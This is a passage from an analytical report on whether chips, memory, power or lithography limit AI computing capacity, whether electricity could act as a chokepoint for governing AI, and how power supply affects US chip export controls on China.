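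These statements are about idle chips, so they are stronger evidence than general complaints about the grid, though they would be stronger still if they gave a number of chips and a length of time. Chips might also sit idle for lack of a building, a cooling system or a transformer, even where the utility has electricity to spare. Patel said in March 2026 that several companies, including Oracle, CoreWeave and Microsoft, were bringing less computing online than promised because of data center delays. The evidence therefore suggests that the supply of powered buildings was the limit in the United States in 2025, but it's less clear how much of the problem was electricity.

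### The memory shortage of 2026

Patel thinks the limit has since moved back to chips. By early 2026, NVIDIA was the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, a South Korean company he ranks as the largest memory maker. Manufacturers had already shifted to AI most of the capacity they could easily move from phones and computers. Patel says that when Google asked TSMC for more chips in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5 to 10 percent more for 2026.

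Memory was even scarcer. Manufacturers lost money on it in 2023 and stopped building new factories. Then AI models began to work through longer texts and chains of reasoning, which require more memory because a model keeps a running record of what it has already processed. Memory prices took about a year to reflect the new demand, and manufacturers took another three to six months to start building. Since a factory takes two years to build, Patel expects little relief before late 2027 or 2028.

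AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which stores a quarter to a third as much per unit of wafer area (a wafer is the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips) as the ordinary memory in a phone. A Blackwell Ultra chip holds 288 gigabytes of it. The same wafer area could have produced 864 to 1,152 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 72 to 96 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

Chip designers can't easily switch to the ordinary kind, because an accelerator has to fetch a model's parameters from memory over and over. A stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory has 2,048 data lines, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second:

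2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 ≈ 2.5 trillion bytes a second

In the same space along the edge of the chip, ordinary memory has 64 to 128 lines, each carrying about 8 billion bits a second, for a total of 64 to 128 billion bytes a second. The processor would receive only a twentieth to a fortieth of the data, so it would be idle most of the time. A company could accept slower answers in return for cheaper computing, but Patel notes that AI companies could already sell a slow, cheap service and don't, because customers want speed.

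By March 2026, ordinary memory had roughly tripled in price, from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to about $12. Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, estimated that memory would account for about 30 percent of the largest technology companies' capital spending that year. It also expected phone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026 and 500 or 600 million in 2027, with most of the decline in cheaper models.

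High prices alone don't show that memory limits AI, though. AI companies can outbid phone makers, so prices may rise because AI companies are getting the memory they need while other buyers go without. Consumer devices still used more than half of the world's memory when Patel spoke. AI companies could take some of that supply, but the phones that disappear first contain the least memory, and factories need time to change what they make. NVIDIA was negotiating three-year contracts with memory manufacturers. A company with such a contract may be waiting for buildings while a smaller rival waits for memory, so the limit can differ between companies as well as between places.

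### What the cloud companies reported

Microsoft was short of computing in the summer of 2026. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Business Insider report in which company executives said Microsoft served its own AI assistant, Copilot, before customers of its cloud service, Azure. This shows that computing was scarce enough to ration, but not whether the shortage came from power, chips or memory.

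Microsoft's October results are also ambiguous. The company spent $45.2 billion on capital projects from July to September, about three-quarters of it on "short-lived assets" such as memory chips and storage, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). The category probably includes accelerators too. This split doesn't show whether equipment or power is the greater problem. Chips cost so much more than power that they would take most of the budget even if they were plentiful, and a cheap transformer that arrives late can hold up billions of dollars of servers.

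Martin (2026), in *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*, reports that Microsoft had told investors in July to expect more than $50 billion of spending in the quarter. Late chips, late buildings or lower prices could each explain why it spent about $5 billion less. Microsoft opened 24 data centers, down from 31 in the previous quarter. Azure's revenue still grew 48 percent, and Microsoft expected 49 to 50 percent growth in the next quarter, so any shortage was not getting noticeably worse.

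The memory shortage is easier to see in Microsoft's consumer business. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room* reports that revenue fell 22 percent for Windows licenses and devices and 14 percent for Xbox consoles, partly because expensive memory had pushed up prices. This fits the view that AI is taking memory from other products, with Microsoft's cloud division in effect competing for it with the company's own console division.

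Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39 percent, its fastest rate in nearly five years. Chief executive Andy Jassy said that customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it. Amazon (2026) projected cloud growth of more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. The company evidently expects to get the chips and power it needs for that growth, although companies have reason to sound confident when they report to investors.

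Money looks more like a possible limit than it did earlier in the year. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion over the 12 months to September, but its capital spending was about $211 billion, a quarter more, which left free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion in its latest quarter, and its shares fell more than 10 percent in after-hours trading, even though cloud revenue had doubled. Meta's free cash flow also turned negative, yet it raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast to $135 billion. All three are still investing heavily, so money is not yet limiting them, but it could if investors lose patience before the new data centers earn enough.

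### Does power add months or years?

CSIS calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power would probably add months, not years, to construction times. They disagree partly about facts and partly about whether to look at particular regions or the whole country.

CSIS bases much of its argument on how developers behave. They care more about how soon a site can get power than about the price of electricity or land, and in Northern Virginia they wait up to seven years for power. CSIS also cites xAI's rented generators, but that case supports Epoch AI's view too, since xAI got its power. CSIS itself expects data center capacity to more than double in 29 states, and reports multi-gigawatt projects in Louisiana and Mississippi, which had no data center capacity before. The shortage in Virginia has therefore sent a lot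 of computing elsewhere. The shortage is harder to avoid for services that need Virginia's dense internet connections, and CSIS expects the region to reach 20 GW or more by 2030 despite the wait.

CSIS's case is stronger on the national supply of dependable power. US power plants had a combined maximum output of 1,318 GW, 172 GW more than in 2010. Much of the growth came from wind and solar farms, while coal plants closed. Using PJM's ratings, CSIS counts coal at 84 percent of its maximum output, gas at 78, onshore wind at 34 and solar at 13. Replacing 1 GW of coal at times of greatest need therefore takes about 6.5 GW of solar (84 divided by 13). On this measure, US capacity has not grown since 2010 and may have shrunk. CSIS concludes that the country has almost no spare capacity, and that each new gigawatt of data centers needs a matching gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region.

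Epoch AI replies that the grid has plenty of spare electricity at most hours, and cites the 76 GW that Norris and colleagues found would be available to customers willing to give up 0.25 percent of their energy. CSIS's claim can also be true, because it describes the hours of highest demand. Which claim matters more depends on how many data centers accept curtailment, and Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has tried curtailment on anything like this scale.

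Epoch AI also differs on why US electricity supply grew slowly, and points to weak demand. Inflation-adjusted electricity prices barely changed for 20 years, which suggests that Americans didn't want much more power. The country may therefore still be able to build plants when it has a reason to. CSIS's own account of the industry's history supports this, since US companies added more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, though developers then didn't face today's turbine backlog.

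To test whether supply can grow fast enough, Epoch AI assumes that US data centers for AI will need 100 GW by 2030. That is about four times California's average demand, and meeting it would require national capacity to grow 2 or 3 percent a year. Epoch AI then adds up possible sources:

| Source, to 2030 | Epoch AI's case | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | More than 200 GW from GE Vernova and Siemens Energy alone | Sales go worldwide, and planners count on about 80% of maximum output |
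| Solar farms | 200 GW at the 2024 rate of installation, counted as 40 GW | At CSIS's 13%, only 26 GW |
| Flexible demand | 76 to 126 GW | Depends on customers accepting cuts, and on local lines |
| Batteries | About 100 GW in operation | They store electricity but don't generate it |

The gas estimate shrinks considerably after accounting for turbines that go to other countries or replace coal plants. The United States accounts for 20 to 40 percent of the turbine makers' revenue. If it got the same share of 200 GW of turbines, it would receive 40 to 80 GW, which planners would count as 32 to 64 GW of dependable capacity. Some of that would have to replace closing coal plants, which CSIS points out utilities must do before they serve new customers. But Epoch AI's figure leaves out Mitsubishi and the smaller manufacturers, and AI companies could buy turbines from other customers. Gas and solar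 together might then supply roughly 60 to 100 GW of dependable capacity, with flexible demand making up any gap. Epoch AI's conclusion is plausible, but it has much less room for error than the headline figures suggest.

It also depends on demand staying near 100 GW. The two groups' assumptions were close in 2025, when CSIS used SemiAnalysis data showing more than 80 GW of US data center projects that could open by 2030. SemiAnalysis's June 2026 forecast is much higher, with additions of 105 GW in 2026 and 2030 alone. If that forecast is right, the sources in the table would probably fall short without much more on-site generation.

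Epoch AI's argument about cost is stronger. In leading data centers, chips cost roughly ten times as much as power, so tripling the price of power would raise the combined cost by about 18 percent. Patel reaches a similar result for the H100, whose hourly cost would rise from $1.40 to about $1.50 if electricity doubled in price. AI companies can therefore pay for expensive alternatives to the grid, though spending more does little to get a transmission line built faster.

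Grid constraints could delay about 20 percent of the data center capacity planned worldwide by 2030, according to a rough estimate in an International Energy Agency report that Wu and colleagues cite. The estimate fits Epoch AI's view at least as well as the view that power sets the limit, although people who hold the second view sometimes use it as support. It implies that about 80 percent of planned capacity would avoid such delays, and a delayed site can still open.

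For the United States as a whole, Epoch AI has the better argument, at least for demand of around 100 GW. The record for power at a single site has kept doubling every ten months, which would be hard to explain if the grid had imposed a national ceiling. CSIS is right about Northern Virginia, and its warning about dependable capacity looks stronger for that region after PJM's two failed auctions since Epoch AI wrote. Epoch AI also judged the delay to be "months" without calculating it, and a six-month delay would still leave the leading sites a third smaller on any given date.

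### The lithography limit in 2030

Patel accepts that power is difficult to get, but expects extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, to set the limit by 2028 or 2029. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them, and each costs $300 million to $400 million. A machine projects a pattern onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, and each exposure of a whole wafer is called a pass.

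His calculation starts from the silicon in one gigawatt of NVIDIA's Rubin generation, measured as IT power. That takes about 55,000 wafers for the most advanced chips, made with what the industry calls a 3-nanometer process, and each wafer needs about 20 EUV passes:

55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes

Another 6,000 wafers of older chips and 170,000 wafers of memory bring the total to about 2 million. The memory needs three times as many wafers as the advanced chips but only about five passes for each. A machine can expose about 75 wafers an hour and works about 90 percent of the time:

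75 × 8,760 × 0.90 ≈ 591,000 passes a year

2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel rounds this to 3.5 machines, which produce enough chips in a year for one gigawatt. They cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the data center.

Chip manufacturers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines. Patel expects ASML to make 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to about 100 a year by 2030. If it makes 90 and 95 in the years between, the total will be 685 to 735 by the end of 2030:

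700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 GW a year

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's goal of adding one gigawatt a week would take about a quarter of the AI computing the industry could add in a year if it used every machine for AI.

The result depends on several assumptions. If half the machines' time went to phones, computers and other products, the limit would be 100 GW. If the last 100 machines arrived too late to produce much in 2030, it would be about 170 GW. Patel also leaves out improvements in the machines. If they worked 25 percent faster by 2030, the limit would rise to 250 GW. The wafer counts are SemiAnalysis's estimates for one generation of chips, so a more efficient design would change the result.

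The main dispute is whether ASML could make more machines. Demand exists, and the machines cost little compared with what they make possible, but each one contains about 18 extremely precise mirrors from Zeiss, a German company that Patel thinks has fewer than a thousand people on this work. ASML's wider supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies. Patel argues that most of them don't believe forecasts of 200 GW a year, so they haven't tried to expand that much, and that it would take years to train people and build capacity if they did. The limit for 2030 therefore depends partly on choices suppliers made in the middle of the decade, and a large enough order in 2026 might have raised it a little.

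Companies could also use older factories. The interviewer pointed out that NVIDIA's A100, made with an older 7-nanometer process, does about a third as many 16-bit calculations as a Blackwell chip. Patel replied that this understates the difference, because modern AI models run on many chips at once and slow down whenever data passes between chips. In one comparison, Blackwell ran two Chinese models about 20 times as well as the older Hopper generation. But Hopper and Blackwell use the same class of manufacturing process, so that gain came from better design rather than better lithography. Patel concedes that designers could bring some of those gains to 7-nanometer chips, and that the industry might do so if it were desperate enough.

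Even if the 200 GW figure is right, power could become the limit before lithography does. In March 2026, the industry was adding 20 to 30 GW of IT power a year. To add 200 GW in 2030, it would have to increase its annual additions by 60 to 80 percent every year. With cooling and losses, that year's chips alone would need about 250 GW of electricity. The large gas turbine makers could produce about 60 GW of turbines a year for all their customers.

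Patel answers that each alternative to large turbines could supply tens of gigawatts. He adds that batteries and rarely used power plants could cover peak demand and free about 20 percent of the US grid, or 200 GW, for data centers. But that is a one-time gain, while his lithography calculation implies enough new chips to draw another 200 GW every year. With 70 percent of AI data centers in the United States, the country would use up the freed capacity in a little over a year. The lithography calculation gives a credible upper limit on chip production, but to show that production would reach it, Patel would need an equally careful calculation for power.

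### Training across several sites

Even if the country has enough power overall, a single training run may need more than any one place can supply. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs could need 4 to 16 GW by 2030 if past trends continue. The biggest site in its November ranking should reach only about 2.3 GW by mid-2028. One way around this is to split the run among several data centers.

In the simplest method, each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. The sites then combine what their copies have learned. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters of two bytes each, and a fiber link between sites carries a trillion bits a second. Sending one full update takes 16 seconds:

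2 trillion bytes × 8 ÷ 1 trillion bits a second = 16 seconds

If a training step takes 20 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, the exchange adds 80 percent to the training time. Exchanging updates every 50 steps adds only 1.6 percent, but the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make training less effective. Engineers can also buy faster links or compress the updates. Connections within a single site are much faster, though. By Patel's figures, one GPU can send about 100 billion bytes a second to another rack in the same building, nearly as much as this link carries for the whole site.

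Splitting a 4 GW run among four sites means that each local grid has to supply only 1 GW, but the total demand stays the same. If all four sites were in PJM's territory, the region would still need the same accredited capacity, so a company gains most by choosing regions with separate supplies. Splitting the run also exposes it to more interruptions. If each site had a flexible contract with 50 cuts a year and none of them coincided, the run would lose part of its computing 200 times a year. Training software would have to continue with three sites while the fourth was offline. Epoch AI notes that operators already manage frequent chip failures during training.

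Epoch AI thinks that training can probably be split across sites, and that AI companies now depend less on a single enormous training run. Answering users' requests is easier to spread out, because a request needs far fewer chips than a training run. The largest available site is therefore unlikely to determine how much AI computing the United States can use. Splitting work across sites doesn't help a company that is short of chips or memory, because the same work needs as many chips at four sites as at one.

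### The limit by period and region

In the table, evidence counts as strong if it rests on measured waits or shortfalls, moderate if informed people give consistent accounts without good measurements, and weak if it rests mainly on forecasts. China appears only briefly because Epoch AI judges that it would lack enough good AI chips even with unlimited power.

| Period | Region | Limit the evidence favors | Strength | Main evidence |
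|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Worldwide | AI chips, especially packaging | Moderate | The H100 shortage and Patel's account of it |
| 2025 | United States | Powered buildings | Moderate | Statements by CSIS and Microsoft about chips without power |
| 2025–26 | Northern Virginia, London, Frankfurt, Amsterdam | Grid connections | Strong | Waits of 7 to 10 years |
| 2026 | PJM region | Dependable generation as well as connections | Strong | Two auctions below the reserve target |
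| 2026 | China | AI chips | Moderate | Epoch AI's judgment of chip quantity and quality |
| 2026 | Worldwide | AI chips and memory | Moderate | TSMC sold out, memory prices tripled |
| 2027–28 | Worldwide | Memory and chip factories | Moderate to weak | Two-year construction times, with little relief before late 2027 |
| 2029–30 | Worldwide | Lithography or power | Weak | Patel's sum, with no equally detailed estimate for power |

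## Whether electricity can be a chokepoint as chips are

Even if power were the tightest limit on AI computing in 2030, that alone would not let a government use it against a rival. A shortage of an input delays everyone who needs it, but denying it to one company or country also requires control of the supply.

### What makes a bottleneck a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a bottleneck that a few actors control and can deny to others who have no good substitute. A shortage of electricians can delay data centers across the United States, but skilled labor isn't a chokepoint because nobody can order 800,000 electricians to stop serving one company. SWIFT, the international bank messaging system, is a chokepoint even though it has room for every bank, because governments can cut off particular banks, as they did with some Russian ones.

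Control is a matter of degree. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, argue that a country's leverage falls quickly once its share of an input drops from 95 percent to 85 percent. Simple arithmetic shows why. If suppliers with 95 percent of a market stopped selling, the others would have to raise their output to 20 times its old level to replace them:

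100 ÷ (100 − 95) = 20

If the suppliers imposing an embargo hold 85 percent of the market, the remaining suppliers would need less than seven times their old output to replace the lost supply, and at 67 percent only three times. An embargo on a single country is even harder to enforce, because the remaining suppliers have to replace only what that country was buying. Clayton and colleagues think an alternative supplier with just 10 percent of the market can be enough for a medium-sized economy to resist much of the pressure.

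A government also needs the authority to use its position. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines how states exploit the hubs of global networks to gather information or to cut others off. In bank messaging, the United States and its allies could do both. On the internet, the United States could collect information but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other countries be cut off. Farrell and Newman don't expect either method to work for commodities that have many suppliers and need no network. Electricity only partly fits that exception because it does need a network, but the network usually serves one region or country, while the equipment for generating power is traded around the world.

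### Four properties, applied to both

Sastry and colleagues attribute the appeal of governing AI through chips to four properties: detectability (outsiders can find large-scale use of the input), excludability (particular users can be denied access to it), quantifiability (regulators can measure it), and a concentrated supply chain (few companies make it). They rate computing power high on all four and algorithms low on detectability and excludability.

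The chip ratings below are theirs. The electricity ratings are a judgment on the same scale and depend on whether a government is dealing with sites at home or in a rival state.

| Property | Advanced chips | Electricity at home | Electricity in a rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | High for large sites | Medium |
| Excludability | High | High on the grid, lower with on-site generation | Low |
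| Quantifiability | High | High for energy, medium for computing | Medium |
| Concentrated supply | High | High for local wires, low for generation | Low |

AI chips are detectable in large part because of the electricity they use. A warehouse of unplugged accelerators looks like any other warehouse, but running them requires substations and cooling plants that satellites can photograph. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centers of more than about 100 MW existed in 2023, few enough for a government to check one by one. They also warn that an operator could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial facility, though nobody had demonstrated this with an AI supercomputer when they wrote. Power records would help less if the data center were beside a metal smelter, because its demand might pass for part of the smelter's.

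Quantifiability is harder to judge. An electricity meter is more precise than any inventory of chips, but it measures energy, and a regulator wants to know about computing. Estimates of how many Rubin GPUs a 100 MW site can run differ by more than a factor of two, and the relationship also changes over time. If the leading sites keep getting 40 percent more computing from each watt every year, a site with a fixed limit of 100 MW could do more than five times as much computing after five years:

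1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4

A regulator could lower a data center's power limit each year to compensate for more efficient chips, but would need to know which chips were inside. A limit on the number of chips has a similar problem as chips improve, but it is easier to correct because the regulator can look up how many calculations each chip model performs.

### Why electricity might give more control than chips

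A chip seller has the most control before the sale. Suppose a company owns a million accelerators at one site, evenly spread in age, and each lasts five years. If its supplier stops selling to it, about 800,000 will still be running a year later. If its utility disconnects the site, all of them will stop as soon as the backup generators run out of diesel, unless the company has its own power plant. Disconnection also stops chips that were smuggled in or bought before any restriction existed, and the same chips can start again when the power returns.

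*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) draws a related distinction between legal control of AI systems and the practical ability to run them. A company that owns its chips and models still cannot use them without power or cooling. Sastry and colleagues mention that whoever holds a chip can shut out its users by disconnecting the power, though this is a crude method.

This advantage is smaller for rented chips. Most users rent computing from a cloud company, which can end one customer's access at any time without affecting the others. A utility can usually cut power only to the whole site. Cutting power is therefore most useful where the chip owner and the user are the same company, or where a cloud company refuses to act against its customer.

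The local utility's monopoly is another source of control. A developer in Virginia can't ask a second company to run transmission lines to its building. Before construction, the developer can still choose another state, which limits the utility's bargaining power. Moving is far more expensive once the developer has spent billions of dollars on a building. A government that wants to attach conditions to electricity would therefore have the most influence over existing data centers, provided the law let it change their terms of service.

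On-site generation does not always remove this kind of control, because a gas plant also needs a continuous supply. A data center with its own turbines may depend on a single pipeline as completely as it once depended on a single utility. Diesel is easier to store than gas and can arrive by truck. A site with solar panels and batteries needs no fuel supplier, so a supplier's control over its power ends once the equipment is sold, as it does with chips.

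### Why electricity is harder to deny

The main objection to treating electricity as a chokepoint is that it has many sources. A company that can't get grid power can choose among turbines, piston engines, fuel cells and solar farms, whereas one that can't get advanced accelerators has to use worse ones or buy smuggled ones. According to Epoch AI, xAI bought a gas plant overseas, took it apart and imported it. Companies have also explored using old electric-car batteries to support data centers. These alternatives can cost more than grid power, but an AI company can usually afford them.

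Electricity is also the same product whether the customer uses it to train an AI model, host a hospital's records or melt steel. An accelerator built for data centers, by contrast, has a fairly narrow range of uses, so a government can restrict it without affecting most of the economy. Most data centers run AI alongside other work, as Sastry and colleagues point out, so a regulator who knows that a site uses 300 MW may not know how much of it goes to AI. They recommend leaving small-scale and non-AI computing out of any controls, but disconnecting a shared site would cut off every customer inside.

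Inside the United States, utilities, states, regional grid operators and FERC share control of electricity, so a company refused in one state can apply in another. Utilities generally have to serve customers on fair terms, and FERC rejected PJM's plan to cut off new large customers before others, partly because the plan appeared discriminatory. A utility that can physically disconnect a data center may therefore have no legal right to do so on the basis of what it computes. Farrell and Newman describe a similar American position on the internet, where access to the hubs gave the government information but no power to exclude anyone. A legislature could give regulators that power over electricity.

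The United States and China each generate nearly all of their own electricity, so neither can disconnect the other's data centers. A country that imports much of its electricity or fuel is more exposed. Russia, for example, has used its control of gas pipelines to pressure its neighbors. But a government planning a large AI industry could choose a domestic fuel, and cutting off its imports would also cut off homes and hospitals.

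### Gas turbines as a chokepoint

A government might try to limit the growth of a rival's power supply by withholding generating equipment. Large gas turbines look like the best candidate. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi together have about 85 percent of the market by Epoch AI's count, and roughly 80 percent according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026). The companies are based in the United States, Germany and Japan, which are allies and could coordinate an embargo.

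The figure depends on what one counts. GreenTech Lead's *GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Power lead gas turbine market* cites a Global Energy Monitor report that puts the three companies' share of gas capacity under construction at only two-thirds. Even the highest of these shares is well below those in advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues report that in 2020 TSMC had about 90 percent of contract manufacturing for chips of the 10-nanometer class or better, with Samsung making the rest, and that NVIDIA designed more than 90 percent of data center GPUs. ASML makes all of the EUV lithography machines. To make advanced chips without foreign help, a country would have to do every one of these steps itself, but it could generate electricity without gas turbines by burning coal.

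The remaining turbine makers could also supply a good deal of AI computing. If the three leaders make about 60 GW of turbines a year and that is 85 percent of the total, the others make about 11 GW:

60 ÷ 0.85 − 60 ≈ 11 GW

That is enough for about six new sites a year the size of Colossus 2, without allowing for spare units. If the leaders' share were only two-thirds, the other makers would make 30 GW. These makers have other customers, but a determined government could outbid many of them.

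Several smaller makers already sell to data centers. Cook (2025) reports that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility agreed in October 2025 to supply a large American technology company with two 380 MW turbines by the end of 2026. JPT's *Gas Turbine Order Furthers Baker Hughes’ Attention on Data Centers* describes an order for ten smaller units that can support up to 250 MW in Georgia and Texas. The two orders total about 1 GW.

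But Baker Hughes is American and South Korea is a US ally, so both companies might have to join an embargo. The suppliers that matter most are those the embargo could not reach, mainly Chinese companies. They are still behind in large turbines. Jiemian's *Global gas turbine capacity shifts toward China as demand surges* explains that Chinese makers long relied on imported technology, often through joint ventures that restricted exports. An analyst quoted by Caixin says that Western and Japanese companies remain ahead in efficient, high-temperature machines.

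China's first export of a domestically developed F-class gas turbine is a 50 MW unit for Kazakhstan, one of three in the order, according to CPNN's *China exports first homegrown F-class heavy-duty gas turbine*. F-class turbines are a widely used heavy-duty type that runs at about 1,400 degrees Celsius. Supplying a gigawatt would take 20 of these 50 MW units, plus spares. A laboratory head at the manufacturer says China has developed models of up to 550 MW, but that doesn't show how many its factories can make or how well they run over many years.

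Chinese companies already sell smaller equipment to the United States. *China’s Jereh Rises After Landing USD341 Million Gas Turbine Generator Order* (Tang, 2026) reports an order for generators to power American data centers. Sales like this give Chinese suppliers customers and experience abroad, which would make an embargo harder to enforce.

A turbine embargo could still delay a gas-dependent country's plans for several years, especially while the established makers have orders for about 220 GW, based on the backlogs reported in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026). Turbines also need spare parts and skilled maintenance, so their makers keep some control after the sale. But about 75% of Siemens Energy's record 102 orders in one quarter had no connection to data centers. An embargo aimed at AI would have to deny turbines to the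 whole country, because a plant built for a city can free other power for a data center.

### Transformers, electrical steel and solar panels

Every large site that connects to a high-voltage grid needs transformers, whichever fuel the power plant burns. That makes them harder to avoid than gas turbines, and leading manufacturers have orders that extend beyond 2027. But a US-led embargo would be difficult because Chinese companies have about 60 percent of the world's transformer manufacturing capacity, according to Caixin.

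China might be able to use transformers against the United States instead. If Chinese companies stopped exporting them, buyers elsewhere would have to compete for equipment from manufacturers that are already sold out, and American data centers could open later. But the 60 percent share overstates this danger, because many of the transformers China makes serve its own grid. Tariffs and security concerns have also reduced the US share of Chinese power-equipment exports from 8.3 to 6.3 percent, although the United States is still the largest buyer. Manufacturers outside China could expand, so a Chinese embargo would probably delay American data centers by a few years rather than limit them permanently.

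Transformer cores are made of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose aligned crystals reduce the energy lost as the magnetic field reverses. Only a limited number of mills make it, so a shortage can delay transformer factories in many countries at once. But China has most of the world's transformer manufacturing capacity, so it almost certainly has large supplies of this steel too. An embargo on the steel that Chinese mills didn't join would leave a large source of supply open, as would an embargo on transformers without China.

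An American-led embargo would work even less well on solar panels, since China makes most of them. A country with enough land and batteries could run data centers on solar power, without turbines or imported fuel. The main obstacles would be the cost and the size of the site, and neither would let a foreign government block the project.

Clayton and colleagues point out that a threat is stronger when it covers several inputs at once, because the target has fewer ways around it. To use such a threat against a country's AI industry, a coalition would have to withhold turbines, engines, fuel cells, panels, batteries and transformers together. The United States and its allies can't do that without China. A coalition that included China could put severe pressure on most other countries, but the United States and China could hardly use it against each other.

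### Control at home and leverage abroad

A government has a much better chance of controlling electricity within its own borders than abroad. It already has legal authority over the companies that own the wires, it can find the large sites, and it can change the law where regulators lack the power to set conditions. It doesn't need a worldwide monopoly to do any of this. If a rival state has its own fuel and factories, the government can at most slow construction there and make it more expensive.

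This difference matters less if governments cooperate. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose building the legal and technical means for an internationally coordinated halt to advanced AI development. They say research is still needed on which levers exist besides computing hardware and security. Electricity could be one, because each government would act on the sites in its own territory and none would have to control a foreign grid. Governments would still need a way to check that the others had done so.

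Domestic control can weaken with use, however. Clayton and colleagues found that Chinese companies responded to US restrictions on semiconductors by doing more of their own research, and an AI company has similar reasons to depend less on a utility that might refuse it. Conditions that apply only to grid connections give companies another reason to build their own power plants. To keep control, a government would have to apply the same conditions to on-site generators, and would need chip export rules to stop companies from moving their accelerators to a country with looser conditions.

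## What power supply does to chip export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants or refuses export licenses. Some people argue that these controls are bound to fail because China can build power plants much faster than the United States. Scarce power in the United States also affects the controls by giving American companies a reason to put their chips in other countries.

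### The argument from Chinese power plants

Some argue that withholding chips from China matters less and less, because electricity limits how much AI computing a country can run and China adds it faster than the United States does. On this view, China will be able to power huge data centers while American chips sit unused until they can be connected to the grid. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang used this reasoning in November 2025 to argue that China would win the AI race. Huang had a commercial interest in the argument, since the controls keep NVIDIA's best chips out of a large market.

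Graylin makes a broader version of this case in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society, a New York institute. He writes that China builds more new electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. He also cites China's industrial robots, researchers and widely used open models, and concludes that denying it chips can't offset these advantages.

The first premise is well supported. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that China generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024.

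But if China has plenty of electricity, then electricity can't be what limits its computing. Epoch AI likewise argues that China's AI chips are too few and too weak, however much power it has. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 and will make 1 to 2 percent as many in 2026. They think China has more than enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly produce.

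The argument could still work if power shortages stopped American companies from using their chips, but the shortages would have to be extreme. If the chips China produces each year provide 2 percent as much computing as America's, American companies would have to leave 98 percent of their new chips unplugged for the two countries to add equal amounts of computing. If the 2 percent counts chips rather than computing, China is probably even further behind.

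Graylin also points out that the best Chinese models, once 12 to 14 months behind the best American ones, are now only two or three months behind. That is a good reason to doubt that the controls have kept Chinese models far behind, but it doesn't show that power plants closed the gap. Graylin himself says the Chinese company DeepSeek developed more efficient methods because chips were scarce.

### Equal computing from Huawei and NVIDIA

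In April 2025, SemiAnalysis compared the CloudMatrix 384, a system from the Chinese company Huawei, with NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting many more of them. The table gives computing power in petaflops, or millions of billions of calculations a second, on 16-bit numbers.

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
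| Computing (petaflops) | 300 | 180 |
| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 |
| Power per petaflop (kW) | 1.86 | 0.81 |
| Petaflops per accelerator | 0.78 | 2.5 |

For the same computing, the Huawei system needs 2.3 times as much power and 3.2 times as many accelerators as the NVIDIA system. A gigawatt of IT power runs about 6,900 of the NVIDIA systems, which contain 497,000 accelerators. To match them, a Chinese company would need about 4,140 Huawei systems, which would contain 1.59 million accelerators and draw 2.3 GW.

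The extra 1.3 GW is affordable. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that subsidies could bring electricity down to about 5.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour for some Chinese data centers. At that price, running the extra load all year would cost about $640 million:

1.31 GW × 8,760 hours × $0.056 per kWh ≈ $640 million

A gigawatt of AI computing rents for $10 billion to $13 billion a year, so the electricity penalty costs about 5 or 6 percent of the rent. The extra electricity is only about 0.1 percent of the 9,500 TWh that China generated in 2023.

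The 1.59 million accelerators are much harder to get. If Chinese factories could deliver only 400,000 in a year, those accelerators would do a quarter of the NVIDIA site's computing and draw about 580 MW. China would get the same computing from them whether it had 1 GW or 100 GW of spare power.

The ratios depend on the workload. Lower-precision calculations would probably favor NVIDIA more, since its Blackwell chips gain a great deal from 4-bit calculation. The Financial Times reported a much smaller gap for answering users' requests, with Chinese chips needing 30 to 50 percent more power than NVIDIA's H20, a weaker chip designed for sale in China. Both systems in the table are from 2025, and newer ones may have changed the gap.

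### When abundant power does weaken the controls

Chip controls leave China with fewer accelerators and with less efficient ones. Abundant power can make up for the lower efficiency, but only if there are enough accelerators to use the power. In the Huawei system, each accelerator accounts for about 1.46 kW, so one gigawatt runs about 687,000 of them:

1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.456 kW ≈ 687,000

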